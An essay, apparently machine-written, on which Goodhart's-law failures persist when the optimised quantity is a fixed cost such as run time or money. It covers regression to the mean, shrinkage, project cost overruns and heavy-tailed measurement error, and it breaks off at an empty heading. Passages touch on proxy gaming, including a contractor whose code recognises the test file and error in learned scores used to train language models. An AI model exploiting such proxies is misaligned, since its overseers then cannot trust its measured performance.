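# Which Goodhart failures survive when the optimised quantity is a fixed physical cost

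## What is Goodhart's law, and what counts as a fixed physical cost?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people start optimising the measure. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England. In a 1975 paper for the Reserve Bank of Australia, he wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." (quoted in Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart*). The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits it to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

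The setting was British monetary policy. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalled that he and his colleagues had estimated how much money people would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank of England used it as one argument for lifting direct limits on bank lending in 1971 and relying on interest rates instead. Within a couple of years, the relationship had broken down for broad money, a total that includes interest-bearing deposits. Goodhart attributed much of this to the policy change itself. Banks now competed so hard for deposits that some borrowers could, arguably, profit by taking out a loan and depositing it back. The relationship held up for a narrower total, which was not the Bank's main measure. He saw a similar pattern abroad, where the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the total the central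 bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

The Bank watched broad money as an indicator of incomes and prices. Many other targets look much less like stand-ins for something else, such as the seconds a program takes to run, the joules a motor draws, or the pounds on an invoice. Goodhart's law covers several kinds of failure, and whether it applies to these targets depends on which kind is meant.

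### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) split the law into "(at least) four" mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) developed them further with simple models. In the later paper, a system has a set of possible states. The person setting the target cares about a goal, G, but doesn't know enough to act on it, so they act on a proxy, M. Optimising means allowing only states where M reaches some threshold, and optimising harder means raising that threshold.

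A programmer has two hundred versions of a program that sorts customer records. She times each version once and keeps the fastest. The versions are the states, and her timer's reading is the proxy. Because she wants small numbers, her threshold moves down instead of up, but the rest of the set-up is the same.

Regressional Goodhart needs nothing more than an imperfect measure. Its model is

M = G + noise,

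where the noise follows a normal distribution. States with a very high M tend to have a high G and also a high error. Among the states that pass the threshold, then, G will on average fall short of M, even if the errors average out to zero over all states. Garrabrant's everyday example is basketball. Height helps, yet the best player is only 6 ft 3, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. The programmer's winner is probably a fast version that also happened to run while the machine was quiet, and its next run will probably be slower (decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse). Manheim and Garrabrant regard the effect as the most fundamental of the four, since no inexact measure escapes it.

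Extremal Goodhart is a matter of range. Selection carries the system into states unlike the ones in which anybody observed the relation between M and G, and out there the relation is different. This can happen because the measure rests on a simplified model, whose missing terms were too small to notice in the ordinary range and grow large outside it. Or the underlying process may change at some point *a*, so that

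G = M + x when M ≤ a, and G = M + y when M > a.

The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, grew to 8 ft 11 in because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball at all, which is a different failure from drafting a tall man who turns out to be an ordinary player. Manheim and Garrabrant also give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind exceeds its design limit.

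In Garrabrant's mathematical version, one draws points from two correlated normal quantities, M and G, and keeps only those inside a large circle. Among a modest number of points, the one with the highest M will usually have a good G too. Among an enormous number, the point with the highest M lies at the very edge of the circle, where M is at its maximum and G is close to zero, so the boundary rather than the correlation determines its G. Similarly, the programmer may find that ordinary versions that are fast on a small sample file are also fast on the full set of records, but that the fastest version on the sample relies on a trick that works only while everything fits in the processor's fast memory.

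In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes on the proxy, M. If the goal, G, causes M, or a third factor causes both, the two move together as long as nobody intervenes. But raising M by a route that does not pass through G leaves G unchanged. For example, someone who wants to be taller might notice that basketball players are tall and take up basketball, which will not make them taller. A teacher who raises students' test grades by altering them also leaves what the students have learned unchanged, though the teacher presumably knows this.

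Garrabrant distinguishes this variant from the others by whether it goes away when one only samples states that already have a high proxy value. In his example, which is nearly the same as the programmer's case, choosing one of several algorithms by its results on test inputs does not change how any of them performs. The programmer therefore has no causal problem until she goes beyond choosing among finished versions and starts editing them to lower the reading, for example by moving half the work to before the timer starts.

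Adversarial Goodhart brings in a second agent with other aims. Aspiring professional players who know that scouts want height might just lie about theirs. The model Manheim and Garrabrant give is less obvious than the example and worth going through. The regulator (their word for whoever sets the target) uses the proxy

M_R = G_R + X,

where X is the part of the proxy that has nothing to do with the regulator's goal. The agent sees this choice and then selects states by a metric of its own,

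M_A = G_A · X,

where G_A is what the agent wants. A product is large when both factors are large and positive, or when both are strongly negative, so the agent's selection leaves a mixture of the two. Then the regulator selects for high M_R. As in the regressional case, this favours high X, and so it clears out the negative pairs. What remains is states in which X is high and G_A is high as well. The agent has got what it wanted out of the regulator's own selection, even though G_A and M_A need not have correlated at all beforehand.

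The programmer faces this variant if outside contractors wrote the two hundred versions and whoever wrote the fastest earns the fee. A contractor who knows the sample file can submit a version that recognises it.

### What it takes to fix a cost

Even an objective measure can fail, because an exact number can still be a proxy for something else. Broad money was a sum in pounds, and its definition settled which deposits to count, but it failed anyway.

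A fixed physical cost is a cost whose unit, boundary and measurement conditions are set before optimisation starts.

The unit of a fixed physical cost, such as seconds, joules or pounds sterling, is the easy part to define. Money isn't strictly physical, because prices are set socially and change. But with a dated price list it is similar enough to time and energy, because two honest clerks with the same list of purchases will reach the same total.

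A cost's boundary is what the cost includes, and physics does not determine it. Suppose version A of a program takes 2 seconds to start up and 1 second to sort a file, while version B takes half a second to start up and 2 seconds to sort. If we time only the sorting, A is faster, at 1 second against 2. If we time the whole run, B is faster, at 2.5 seconds against 3. Neither measurement is more objective. A suits a firm that starts the program once a month and sorts files all day, while B suits a clerk who opens it for one file at a time. Similarly, an energy cost may or may not include the cooling fans, and a monetary cost may or may not include the programmer's salary.

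The conditions must also be specified, because a program's running time depends on the machine, the file, the load and whether the records are already in memory. Even when all of these are held steady, running time varies from run to run, so the conditions must include a rule for turning many runs into one number, such as the mean. Once the conditions are set, each version of the program has a true cost, C, whether or not anyone measures it well.

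A cost is fixed only if its definition is set before optimisation starts, and people will be tempted to drop this condition. A programmer who sees the results and then decides that start-up time should not count has used the definition to pick the winner. The cost was not fixed in that case, even though it is still a physical quantity measured in seconds.

### Three gaps between the timer and the goal

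Even after doing all this, a programmer has a timer reading that differs from what she wants. This difference is easier to understand in three parts.

The first gap is between the reading and the true cost under the test conditions. The timer may be coarse or biased, another process may have started during the run, or someone may have interfered with the clock. The second is between the true cost under test and the true cost in use, since customers have different machines and files. The third is between the true cost and what people ultimately want, since they presumably don't care about run time for its own sake.

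Some invented numbers show why the first two need separate treatment. Say the winning version had a reading of 8.1 seconds. Over many runs under the test conditions it averages 8.6 seconds, and on a customer's older machine, with the customer's own records, it averages 11.0. The reading was 2.9 seconds too optimistic about use, and the error splits exactly:

reading − cost in use = (reading − cost under test) + (cost under test − cost in use)

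−2.9 = −0.5 + −2.4

Timing each version a hundred times would shrink at least the random part of the first term, and testing on the customer's machine with the customer's records would deal with the second. Neither change would reduce the other term.

The third gap can't be included in this sum because it isn't measured in seconds. The customer wants sorted records, with none missing (the correctness constraint), from a program that a colleague can still repair next year. People may disagree about how much any of this is worth, and timing the program can't resolve that disagreement.

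Fixing the cost helps with some of the gaps more than others. It helps most with the first, because anyone with a better timer can now check the reading against a definite quantity. How much it helps with the second depends on whether the person who wrote down the conditions guessed the use correctly. It does nothing for the third, and may make it easier to forget.

### If the proxy were the goal

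Every mechanism in the taxonomy needs a gap between M and G. Suppose that M equals G in every state the optimiser can reach, including the states that interventions and other agents bring about. Then M − G is zero everywhere, so selection has no error to favour and there is no regressional effect. Extremal Goodhart requires a region where the relation between M and G changes, but here they are equal throughout. Causal Goodhart requires a way of moving M without moving G by the same amount, but whatever moves M moves G equally. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with other aims may gain something for itself, but it can improve M only by improving G, so the person who set the target loses nothing. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) makes the same point, that none of these problems would arise for a system that optimised what people wanted directly.

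That argument requires the reading and the goal to agree on every version, including those nobody has timed yet. To someone who had only met people between five and seven feet tall, Wadlow's height would have seemed a good basis for a prediction.

A rule can also make the proxy equal the goal by definition. If the rules of a programming contest say that the lowest official reading wins, the entrant with that reading has won even if the timer was wrong. This closes the gaps by narrowing the goal to match the proxy, which works for contests but doesn't much help someone who has records to sort.

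Every Goodhart failure requires an open gap. To assess a target in energy, time or money, we therefore need to find out which of the three gaps remains open and which mechanism can operate there.

### Are there really four?

Asking which of the four failures survive assumes that there are four and that they are all of the same kind. Users of the taxonomy have doubted both assumptions.

One critic objected that the regressional kind isn't Goodhart's law at all, and that any natural definition that included it would have to be very broad. Suppose taller players really are better on average all the way up the range. Height is then a decent but imperfect guide to ability both before and after anyone selects on it, so the measure has not stopped being good and no regularity has collapsed. The only problem left is that people who cannot measure a thing perfectly will not optimise it perfectly,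 which is obvious without a law. The critic would rather keep the name for failures beyond that irreducible error.

Manheim and Garrabrant have a definition that gives them an answer of sorts. They call something a Goodhart effect when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy collapse. Does it collapse in the regressional case? Majka and El-Mhamdi worked this out for a normally distributed goal and a normally distributed error, and the result gives something to both sides. Let the goal have variance *a* and the error a smaller variance *b*, and (to keep it simple) let the two be independent. Among states with M above a high threshold *m*, the average goal is approximately

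a/(a + b) · m,

which keeps rising as the threshold rises. With a goal four times as variable as the error, it comes to about 80% of the threshold. Meanwhile the correlation between M and G among those same states shrinks towards zero, in proportion to 1/m. The reason is that nearly everything above a very high threshold is only just above it. M hardly varies any more among the survivors, while the error varies about as much as it did.

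Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign Goodhart. They distinguish it from a weak form, in which the average goal stays stuck below its maximum, and a strong form, in which optimisation drives the goal to its minimum. The limit does not apply literally to the programmer, because a running time cannot fall for ever, but her situation is similar. She can no longer rank her best few versions by single readings, although she was still right to pick low ones.

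The critic seems right about the harm, and Manheim and Garrabrant about the statistics. Garrabrant described regressional failure as by far the most benign of the four kinds, and advised anyone facing only that kind to keep choosing the option with the best proxy value. It must survive for a fixed physical cost wherever the reading contains error, but it is fairly mild. Although the programmer will be too optimistic about her winner, that alone doesn't mean she should have chosen another.

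The adversarial class raises a different difficulty because it describes who is involved, whereas the other three describe what happens between two quantities. A single failure can therefore belong to it and to another class at once. The critic had mostly accepted this mismatch, because no single formalism seems to capture the whole phenomenon, but still found the class very broad compared with the others and worth dividing further. The class also causes trouble in practice. The post *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* describes an attempt to classify the effects of having power. People who deceive the powerful look adversarial, but people also agree more with someone of higher status without any hostility, which felt regressional to the post's author.

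Goodhart's own case is hard to classify. Garrabrant considers the adversarial mechanism the main one behind the original law, and the banks certainly had their own aims. But by Goodhart's account, the banks were pursuing market share, and the authorities' own reform prompted them to do so, which looks like the causal mechanism.

Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, counts the failures differently. He lists four for a single optimiser, splitting the extremal kind in two, and discusses adversarial Goodhart separately, under systems with several agents. This classification seems better, because in the joint paper, too, the other agents do their damage through the earlier mechanisms: they worsen the regressional error, push the system to extremes or intervene on the causes. In the model with the product, this dependence is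 complete. The agent can affect the outcome only through X, the regulator's error, and if X were zero everywhere, the agent would have nothing to select on.

The count of surviving failures therefore covers three mechanisms, with a separate question about who is operating them. Without the contractors, the programmer still has a noisy timer and an unrepresentative sample file. But if she could remove the noise, the bad extremes and the side routes to a low reading, the contractors would have nothing left to exploit, however much they wanted the fee.

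The number of variants observed also depends on how hard people have optimised the quantity. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the variants tend to appear as optimisation power increases, roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. If they are right, finding no failures in two hundred versions is weak evidence that none will appear when an automated search tries two hundred million.

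## How much does noise mislead someone who picks the cheapest measured option?

The version the programmer measured as fastest will probably run slower when she times it again, even if her timer is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this form of regressional Goodhart in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that the disappointment can be substantial. They wrote about choosing the option with the highest estimated value, but the argument applies equally to choosing the one with the lowest estimated cost.

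### Why the winning reading is too low

Write Cᵢ for the true cost of version i and Rᵢ for its reading, so that

Rᵢ = Cᵢ + eᵢ,

where the error eᵢ averages zero. The programmer picks version w, which has the lowest reading.

That reading can't be higher than the reading of any other version, including whichever version is truly the cheapest. The cheapest version's reading is on average equal to its true cost. And whatever she picks can't really be cheaper than the cheapest version. Therefore

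average of R_w ≤ lowest true cost ≤ average of C_w.

The winning reading is too low on average whenever noise could change which version wins. This holds whatever the shape of the error distribution, and whether or not the errors of different versions are independent.

Calculating the size of the effect requires further assumptions. Smith and Winkler took three options, each with a true value of zero, and gave each estimate a normal error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment (the average amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value) is 85% of the standard deviation of a single estimate's error.

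Real options are rarely exactly equal, so Smith and Winkler also spread the three out in equal steps. The figures they first printed for this case were wrong because of a simulation error that Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants noticed. Their 2007 correction gives the corrected figures. In the table, the steps and the disappointment are both in units of the noise.

| Step between options | Disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
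|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The curse weakens as the options move apart, because real differences increasingly decide the winner, but it weakens much more slowly than in the original figures. When the steps between options are as large as the noise, someone picks the right option almost three times in four and still overestimates how good it is by about half a unit.

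### How the error grows with the search

Now suppose that every version of the program truly takes 100 milliseconds (ms), and a single timing has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 ms. The programmer doesn't know the versions are equally fast, so she looks for the fastest one.

How low will her best reading be? The chance that a normal error falls more than z standard deviations below zero shrinks roughly like e^(−z²/2). With n versions, the luckiest reading should lie about where that chance is one in n. Setting e^(−z²/2) equal to 1/n gives z = √(2 ln n), so the winner's error is roughly

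σ · √(2 ln n),

where σ is the noise in one timing.

This rough answer is also a ceiling. Let L be the amount by which the luckiest reading falls below the truth, and let t be any positive number. Then

e^(t · average of L) ≤ average of e^(tL) ≤ n · e^(t²σ²/2).

The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards (this is Jensen's inequality). For the second, e^(tL) is one of n positive terms, one for each version, so it can't exceed their sum, and each term averages e^(t²σ²/2) when the error is normal. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

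average of L ≤ (ln n)/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln n)/σ, and there it equals σ√(2 ln n).

The ceiling is a little too high for searches of ordinary size. If the errors are independent, the chance that all n of them stay below a value z is the chance for one error raised to the power n, as *Asymptotic Estimation of the Maximum of n Normal Random Variables* derives. The average of the largest error has no neat formula, but Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, found that

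(0.2069 · ln ln n + 0.942)⁴

comes close for any n from 2 to 100 million. For 100 versions it gives 2.5, where the square-root rule gives 3.0. For 10,000 it gives just under 3.9 against 4.3.

The lowest reading among 100 versions will be about 97.5 ms, and among 10,000 about 96.15 ms. If the programmer times either winner again, she will get about 100 ms. A team that kept enlarging its search and published its best reading after each round could report steady progress for years without making anything faster.

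The error grows slowly with the number of versions tested, though. It only about doubles, from 2.7 ms to 5.7 ms, between the programmer's two hundred versions and an automated search of a hundred million. This assumes the measurement noise is normally distributed. If the noise is heavy-tailed, the error can grow much faster.

### A wrong estimate and a wrong choice

The programmer's estimate is badly wrong, but she hasn't made a bad choice, since all the versions are equally fast. Andrew Gelman's post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) draws the same distinction.

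If the versions do differ, Garrabrant's advice to keep choosing the best proxy value holds, provided all the timings are equally noisy and the person choosing has no prior reason to expect one version to be faster than another. The same correction then applies to every reading. Two versions measured at 97 and 98 probably both take longer than measured, but the first is still the better guess for the faster one.

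When options have unequal noise, a slower one can often have the lower reading. Suppose one version truly takes 100 ms, with noise of 0.5 ms (standard deviation), and another takes 101 ms, with noise of 5 ms because it relies on a busy network drive. The difference between their readings has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 5²), or about 5.02 ms, so the real gap of 1 ms is a fifth of a standard deviation. The slower version will have the lower reading about 42% of the time.

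She loses only 1 ms if she chooses wrongly here, and 0.42 ms on average over many such comparisons. The lowest measurement, which she picks, is about 2 ms too low on average. Even in a case built to produce wrong choices, the error in the estimate is several times larger than the average loss from choosing wrongly.

More searching makes the choice worse. With a hundred versions of each kind, the best reading will be about 98.7 ms among the steady versions and about 88.5 ms among the erratic ones, so the programmer will now pick a slow, erratic version practically every time. *Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse* describes a similar result in a simulation where a searcher samples points from a landscape with one noisy region. Over 1,000 runs, the chosen maxima fell into two clusters, because lucky readings from the noisy region sometimes exceeded the real peak.

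A reader of Luke Muehlhauser's post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) gave an example with boxes of gold coins, where more is better. Each box is labelled with an estimate of its contents and a number showing how noisy the estimate is. One box is marked 50, with almost no noise. Nine others have very noisy estimates, which the reader generated at random: 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The obvious pick is the box marked 60. But all nine noisy boxes actually hold 45 coins, fewer than the box marked 50, even though five of them have higher estimates.

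### Correcting the reading

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to correct each estimate before choosing. Suppose the programmer believes, before timing anything, that true running times are normally distributed around a mean μ with standard deviation τ. After a reading R with noise σ, her best estimate of the true time is

μ + τ²/(τ² + σ²) · (R − μ).

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each reading towards the mean. The same fraction appeared in Majka and El-Mhamdi's result, where it gave the average goal above a high threshold. The fraction is close to one when the versions differ a lot and the timer is precise, and close to zero when the readings are mostly noise.

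Shrinkage can also change which version she picks. Suppose she expects times of around 102 ms, give or take 2, and measures the erratic version at 97 ms and the steady one at 100.2 ms. The fraction for the erratic version is 4/29, so its estimate moves most of the way back towards 102, to 101.3 ms. The fraction for the steady version is 4/4.25, so its estimate is 100.3 ms, and she now picks the steady version.

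Choosing the best corrected estimate doesn't bring the bias back. One of Muehlhauser's readers suspected that it would, because the correction merely produces a new batch of estimates to choose from. But a raw reading is right on average over repeated timings of a given version, whereas a corrected estimate is right on average over all the versions that might have produced the readings she has. The second average is the one that matters because she knows the readings, but not the true times, when she chooses. Her choice depends only on those readings, which the corrected estimates are already based on.

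All this assumes that the programmer's initial beliefs about the versions were sound, and another of Muehlhauser's readers complained that it isn't obvious which beliefs to start from. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that too wide a prior leaves some of the bias in place. In the example where every version takes 100 ms, a programmer who wrongly thought that they varied by 2 ms would correct a winning reading of 97.5 ms only to 98.0 ms, leaving four-fifths of the error.

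She can do better by estimating the spread from the readings themselves. Their variance should be about τ² + σ², so if she knows that the noise is 1 ms and the readings of her two hundred versions also vary by about 1 ms, the real differences between them are probably small. With only three versions, she would learn almost nothing this way.

In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) developed a shrinkage method for organisations that run many experiments. It gives each experiment its own shrinkage factor, so the results depend less on the choice of prior. They report that it reduced bias more than existing methods did in simulations and in tests at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. The method still needs some assumption about how much the options differ.

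### Measuring again

The programmer can also reduce the noise by averaging m timings of each version, which shrinks independent errors to σ/√m. With a hundred timings each, her noise would fall from 1 ms to 0.1 ms, and the lowest result among 10,000 equally fast versions would be about 99.6 ms instead of 96.15 ms.

That takes a million runs. She would need fewer runs if she timed every version once and then retimed only the leaders, roughly as one of Muehlhauser's readers advised. She could keep the best hundred versions, discard their first readings and time each of them a hundred times, for 20,000 runs in all. Picking the lowest of the new averages reintroduces a small winner's curse, making the chosen version look about 0.25 ms faster than it is.

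Averaging does not remove an error that recurs in every run. A clock that runs 2% slow affects all the versions alike, so it does not change which one looks fastest, but some errors affect only one version. If a version's file happens to be in memory throughout a session, that version will look fast in every run of that session, and timing it more often will make the tester more certain of the misleading result.

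Once she has a winner, the simplest check is to time it again and report only the new reading. Picking the fastest version favours timings that err low, and an independent new timing doesn't have that bias. Unlike shrinkage, this requires no assumptions about how the versions vary.

She can easily lose the benefit of a fresh reading. If she dislikes the result and keeps moving to the next runner-up until some version does well on its second timing, she is selecting on the second timings too. A fresh reading also can't bring back a better version that she discarded in the first round. It gives her an unbiased timing, under the test conditions, of whichever version she picked, but that version may still run slower on the customer's older machine.

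### Cost overruns in large projects

A cost in money often can't be measured again. A government can't build a tunnel twice to find out whether the estimate was low by chance. The second measurement is the final account, which arrives years after the choice.

The simplest case is a tender. If several builders make honest but imperfect estimates of what a job will cost them, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost and may well lose money on the contract. Economists call this the winner's curse. Here the bidder bears the loss, at least until the contract is renegotiated.

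Public works raise the same issue on a much larger scale, and people have argued for two decades about whether their cost overruns come from bad luck or deliberate underestimation. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) studied 258 transport projects worth $90 billion in 20 countries. They compared actual construction costs, adjusted for inflation, with the estimates decision-makers had when they decided to build. Actual costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects, and the average overrun was 28%. Rail projects ran over by 45% on average, bridges and tunnels by 34% and roads by 20%.

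They concluded that the best explanation was strategic misrepresentation, "i.e., lying", and that error could not explain this. They had two main statistical arguments. Honest mistakes should be overestimates about as often as underestimates, and these weren't. Forecasters should also learn from honest mistakes, yet underestimation was about as large as it had been 70 years earlier. Optimism seemed unlikely to explain why a whole profession had been wrong in the same direction for so long. Promoters had an obvious motive to lie, since a project that looks cheap is more likely to go ahead.

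The programmer's example shows the problem with the first argument, which Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) pointed out in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*. Honest errors should balance out over all the projects considered, but Flyvbjerg and his co-authors could observe only the ones that were built. If a low estimate makes a project even slightly more likely to go ahead, the projects that get built will have overrun on average, even if nobody lied.

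Eliasson and Fosgerau proved this in a fairly general model, where politics or accident may also influence the decision as long as the estimate has some effect. They also proved that a stricter threshold increases the bias, so a ministry that reacts to overruns by demanding better-looking projects will get larger overruns.

To see whether the effect could be large enough, they took the 461 road and rail schemes that competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010–2021. They treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added random errors to create forecasts, and selected the 100 schemes with the highest forecast ratio of benefits to costs. With errors of about 30%, the selected schemes cost about 15% more than forecast on average. With errors of about 50%, the overrun was around 30%, close to what Flyvbjerg and colleagues had found.

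The simulation shows that selection could produce overruns of the observed size, but only if the estimates are very rough. That much error is perhaps not implausible, since the overruns in the 2002 sample had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. Eliasson and Fosgerau claimed only that selection could produce such overruns. They accepted that there was substantial evidence of deliberate deception, and wrote that they could refute Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion.

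They also disagreed with Flyvbjerg on policy, since he had argued in later work that forecasts this poor make cost-benefit analysis strongly misleading. In the Swedish simulation, the selected schemes still had much better true ratios than schemes picked at random, even with large errors. The choices were mostly good despite the wrong estimates, as with the programmer's equally noisy timings.

The argument about learning has survived better. Selection explains why projects chosen on naive forecasts run over budget, but it doesn't explain why nobody corrected for it in 70 years. One correction is an "uplift", which adds the usual overrun to each new estimate. Eliasson and Fosgerau noted that applying the same uplift to every project makes the total budget more realistic without changing which projects are chosen, while uplifts that vary by class of project can also improve the choice. Varying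 the uplift this way is close to shrinkage with a separate prior for each class. Dishonesty might explain the failure to use such corrections, but so might ordinary institutional neglect.

The better evidence for lying comes from people who described doing it. Martin Wachs, a planning scholar, interviewed officials, consultants and planners who had worked on American transit projects. Many told him they had to "cook" their forecasts to satisfy their superiors. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) reports that later interviews with other planners gave similar results. One said that planners often know the real costs, but that it is hard to tell them to politicians who fear losing national funding. Selection can't explain this testimony. However, the testimony doesn't establish how many of the 258 projects involved lying, and Wachs regarded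 most of his evidence as circumstantial.

The 2018 paper also repeats the argument that honest errors would be roughly random, and its discussion of root causes doesn't cover selection. That omission is unfortunate because, although the dataset had grown to 2,062 projects, adding completed projects can't show whether selection or lying explains the overruns, since both predict that completed projects will run over.

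Some proposed tests have the same weakness. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors suggested in 2002 comparing projects that compete for approval with projects that receive money under a fixed formula, where promoters have less reason to lie. But less competition also means less selection on lucky estimates, so both explanations predict smaller overruns under the formula. Eliasson and Fosgerau derived a test that needs only completed projects. If errors add to the true payoff, their model predicts that the projects with the best actual payoffs should show the least bias. A different result would count against the model, but the predicted result wouldn't rule out lying, since the worst projects presumably need the biggest lies to win approval.

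Information about the rejected projects would help most. Nobody will ever know what they would have cost, but outsiders with no stake in the decision could estimate the cost of every candidate before the choice is made. If selection alone explains the underestimates, the promoters' figures should match the outsiders' on average across the full list and be lower only among the winners. If promoters shade their estimates downward, their figures should be lower across the full list.

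Even this would not separate lying from sincere optimism, because an enthusiastic promoter will also give a lower estimate than a detached outsider. To tell them apart, we would need to know what the promoters believed, from internal documents or from interviews on a much larger scale than Wachs's. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors called for such interviews in 2002, but noted that people who have fabricated an estimate are unlikely to tell a researcher.

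## When does measurement error swamp the real saving?

When timing noise follows a normal distribution, the programmer's lowest reading understates the running time, but choosing that version is still sensible. If very large errors are common enough, however, stricter selection mostly favours versions with large timing errors, and the versions she keeps can be no faster on average than versions drawn at random.

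### Why the tail of the error decides

Suppose the programmer keeps every version that appears to save at least t milliseconds compared with the program she uses now. The apparent saving is the true saving plus an error. A version that truly saves s milliseconds needs an error of at least t − s to get through, while a version that saves nothing needs an error of at least t. Write T(x) for the chance that an error is x or more. If the error has nothing to do with the true saving, then

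odds of a real saver after selection = odds before selection × T(t − s)/T(t).

As the threshold t rises, the last fraction grows without limit if the error is normal, because the tail of a normal curve falls away faster and faster. If the error is exponential, the fraction stays constant. If the error follows a power law, with a tail that falls like 1/x² or another power, the fraction shrinks towards one, so passing a very high threshold is almost no evidence of whether a version is really faster.

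*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved more general results of this sort. The paper mainly concerns the learned scores that developers use to train language models, but two of its theorems require only that the proxy be the sum of a value V and an independent error X, and that the threshold keep rising.

Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed error. The error must be subexponential, which means roughly that when two independent errors add up to something enormous, one of them is nearly always enormous by itself. The value must have a finite average and a much lighter tail than the error: for some power p greater than one,

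t^p · (chance that V > t) / (chance that X > t) → 0.

Under these conditions, the average value of the selected options falls back to the average of all options. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

Theorem 6 covers errors whose tail falls faster than any exponential, in the sense that

(chance that X > t + 1) / (chance that X > t) → 0.

Normal errors qualify. The average value among the survivors then rises without limit, provided that V itself has no upper limit.

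A saving has an upper limit. A program that takes 100 ms can't save more than 100 ms, so Theorem 6 doesn't apply to costs as it stands. The odds formula suggests that, with normal error, the survivors' average saving instead climbs towards the largest saving available. Theorem 5 still applies in full, because a quantity with an upper limit has no tail beyond that limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) showed that a heavy-tailed error does little harm if the goal has an even heavier tail, since the very best readings then come from exceptionally good options. That result can't help here, because the limit on savings rules out such a tail.

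A working timer can't show less than zero, so the apparent saving also stops at 100 ms and the threshold can't rise forever. Kwa and colleagues had the same problem with their scores, and they count an error as effectively heavy-tailed if it can get large enough and a heavy-tailed curve fits it over its actual range. For a cost, the thresholds that matter are the ones someone might really set.

### A worked example with a capped saving

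The numbers here are invented, and the results are calculated from them, not taken from any of these papers. The program takes ten seconds, so the floor at zero hardly matters. One version in a hundred truly saves 10 ms and the rest save nothing. The programmer keeps only versions that appear to save at least 40 ms.

The normal error has a standard deviation of 5 ms. The exponential error has a mean of 5 ms. The Pareto error follows a power law with an exponent of 2 (its tail falls like 1/x²) and a minimum of 2.5 ms, so its mean is also 5 ms.

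| Error | Real savers among those kept | Average apparent saving of kept real savers | Average apparent saving of kept non-savers | Versions tried for each one kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.99% | 40.8 ms | 40.6 ms | about 100 billion |
| Exponential | 7% | 45 ms | 45 ms | about 2,800 |
| Pareto | 1.8% | 70 ms | 80 ms | about 250 |

The shares follow from the odds formula. A real saver needs an error of 30 ms and a non-saver needs 40 ms. With normal error, the smaller error is about 1.6 million times as likely, which easily overcomes starting odds of 1 to 99. With exponential error, it is e², or 7.4, times as likely. With Pareto error, it is only (40/30)², or 1.8, times as likely, so the selection has barely improved on picking at random. (The exponential and Pareto errors always flatter a version here. Subtracting their 5 ms mean leaves the exponential share unchanged and lowers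 the Pareto share to 1.6%.)

With normal error, a programmer would have to try about 100 billion versions to see one pass the 40 ms threshold (last column), so the reassuring 99.99% applies to a situation she will almost certainly never be in. If one of her two hundred versions does pass, she should suspect that her errors are not normal.

Lowering the threshold helps a lot when the error is heavy-tailed. With Pareto error, the share of real savers peaks at 20% at a threshold of 12.5 ms, then falls to 1.8% at 40 ms and 1.2% at 100 ms, close to the initial 1%. With exponential error, the share is 7% at every threshold from 10 ms upwards.

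El-Mhamdi and Hoang call these two patterns strong and weak Goodhart. They added an independent error to a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential error, the average goal rose with selection and then levelled off, at about one average error below the maximum if the errors were small. With power-law error, the average goal rose, dropped sharply, and ended where it would have been with no selection. Beyond a certain point, the reading and the goal were negatively correlated among the selected items.

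The correlation in the Pareto row is negative because the non-savers that get in have a higher average apparent saving than the real savers, 80 ms against 70 ms. A power-law error that exceeds a high bar tends to exceed it by a lot, and by more the higher the bar. Non-savers need a larger error to get in, so those that do overshoot further. Ranking the survivors by apparent saving would therefore favour the non-savers.

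If the programmer knows that nothing can really save much more than 10 ms, she can do better by discarding the largest apparent savings. With Pareto error, keeping only apparent savings between 12.5 and 15 ms raises the share of real savers from 20% to 38%. Kwa and colleagues warn that limiting a score can backfire when the true value is heavy-tailed. For example, if designers ignore huge gains and losses when scoring a trading program, the score doesn't reward those gains or penalise those losses. Limiting the score avoids this problem when the true saving has a ceiling, which is an advantage of physical costs, but the programmer has to know roughly where the ceiling is.

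### When the error depends on the version

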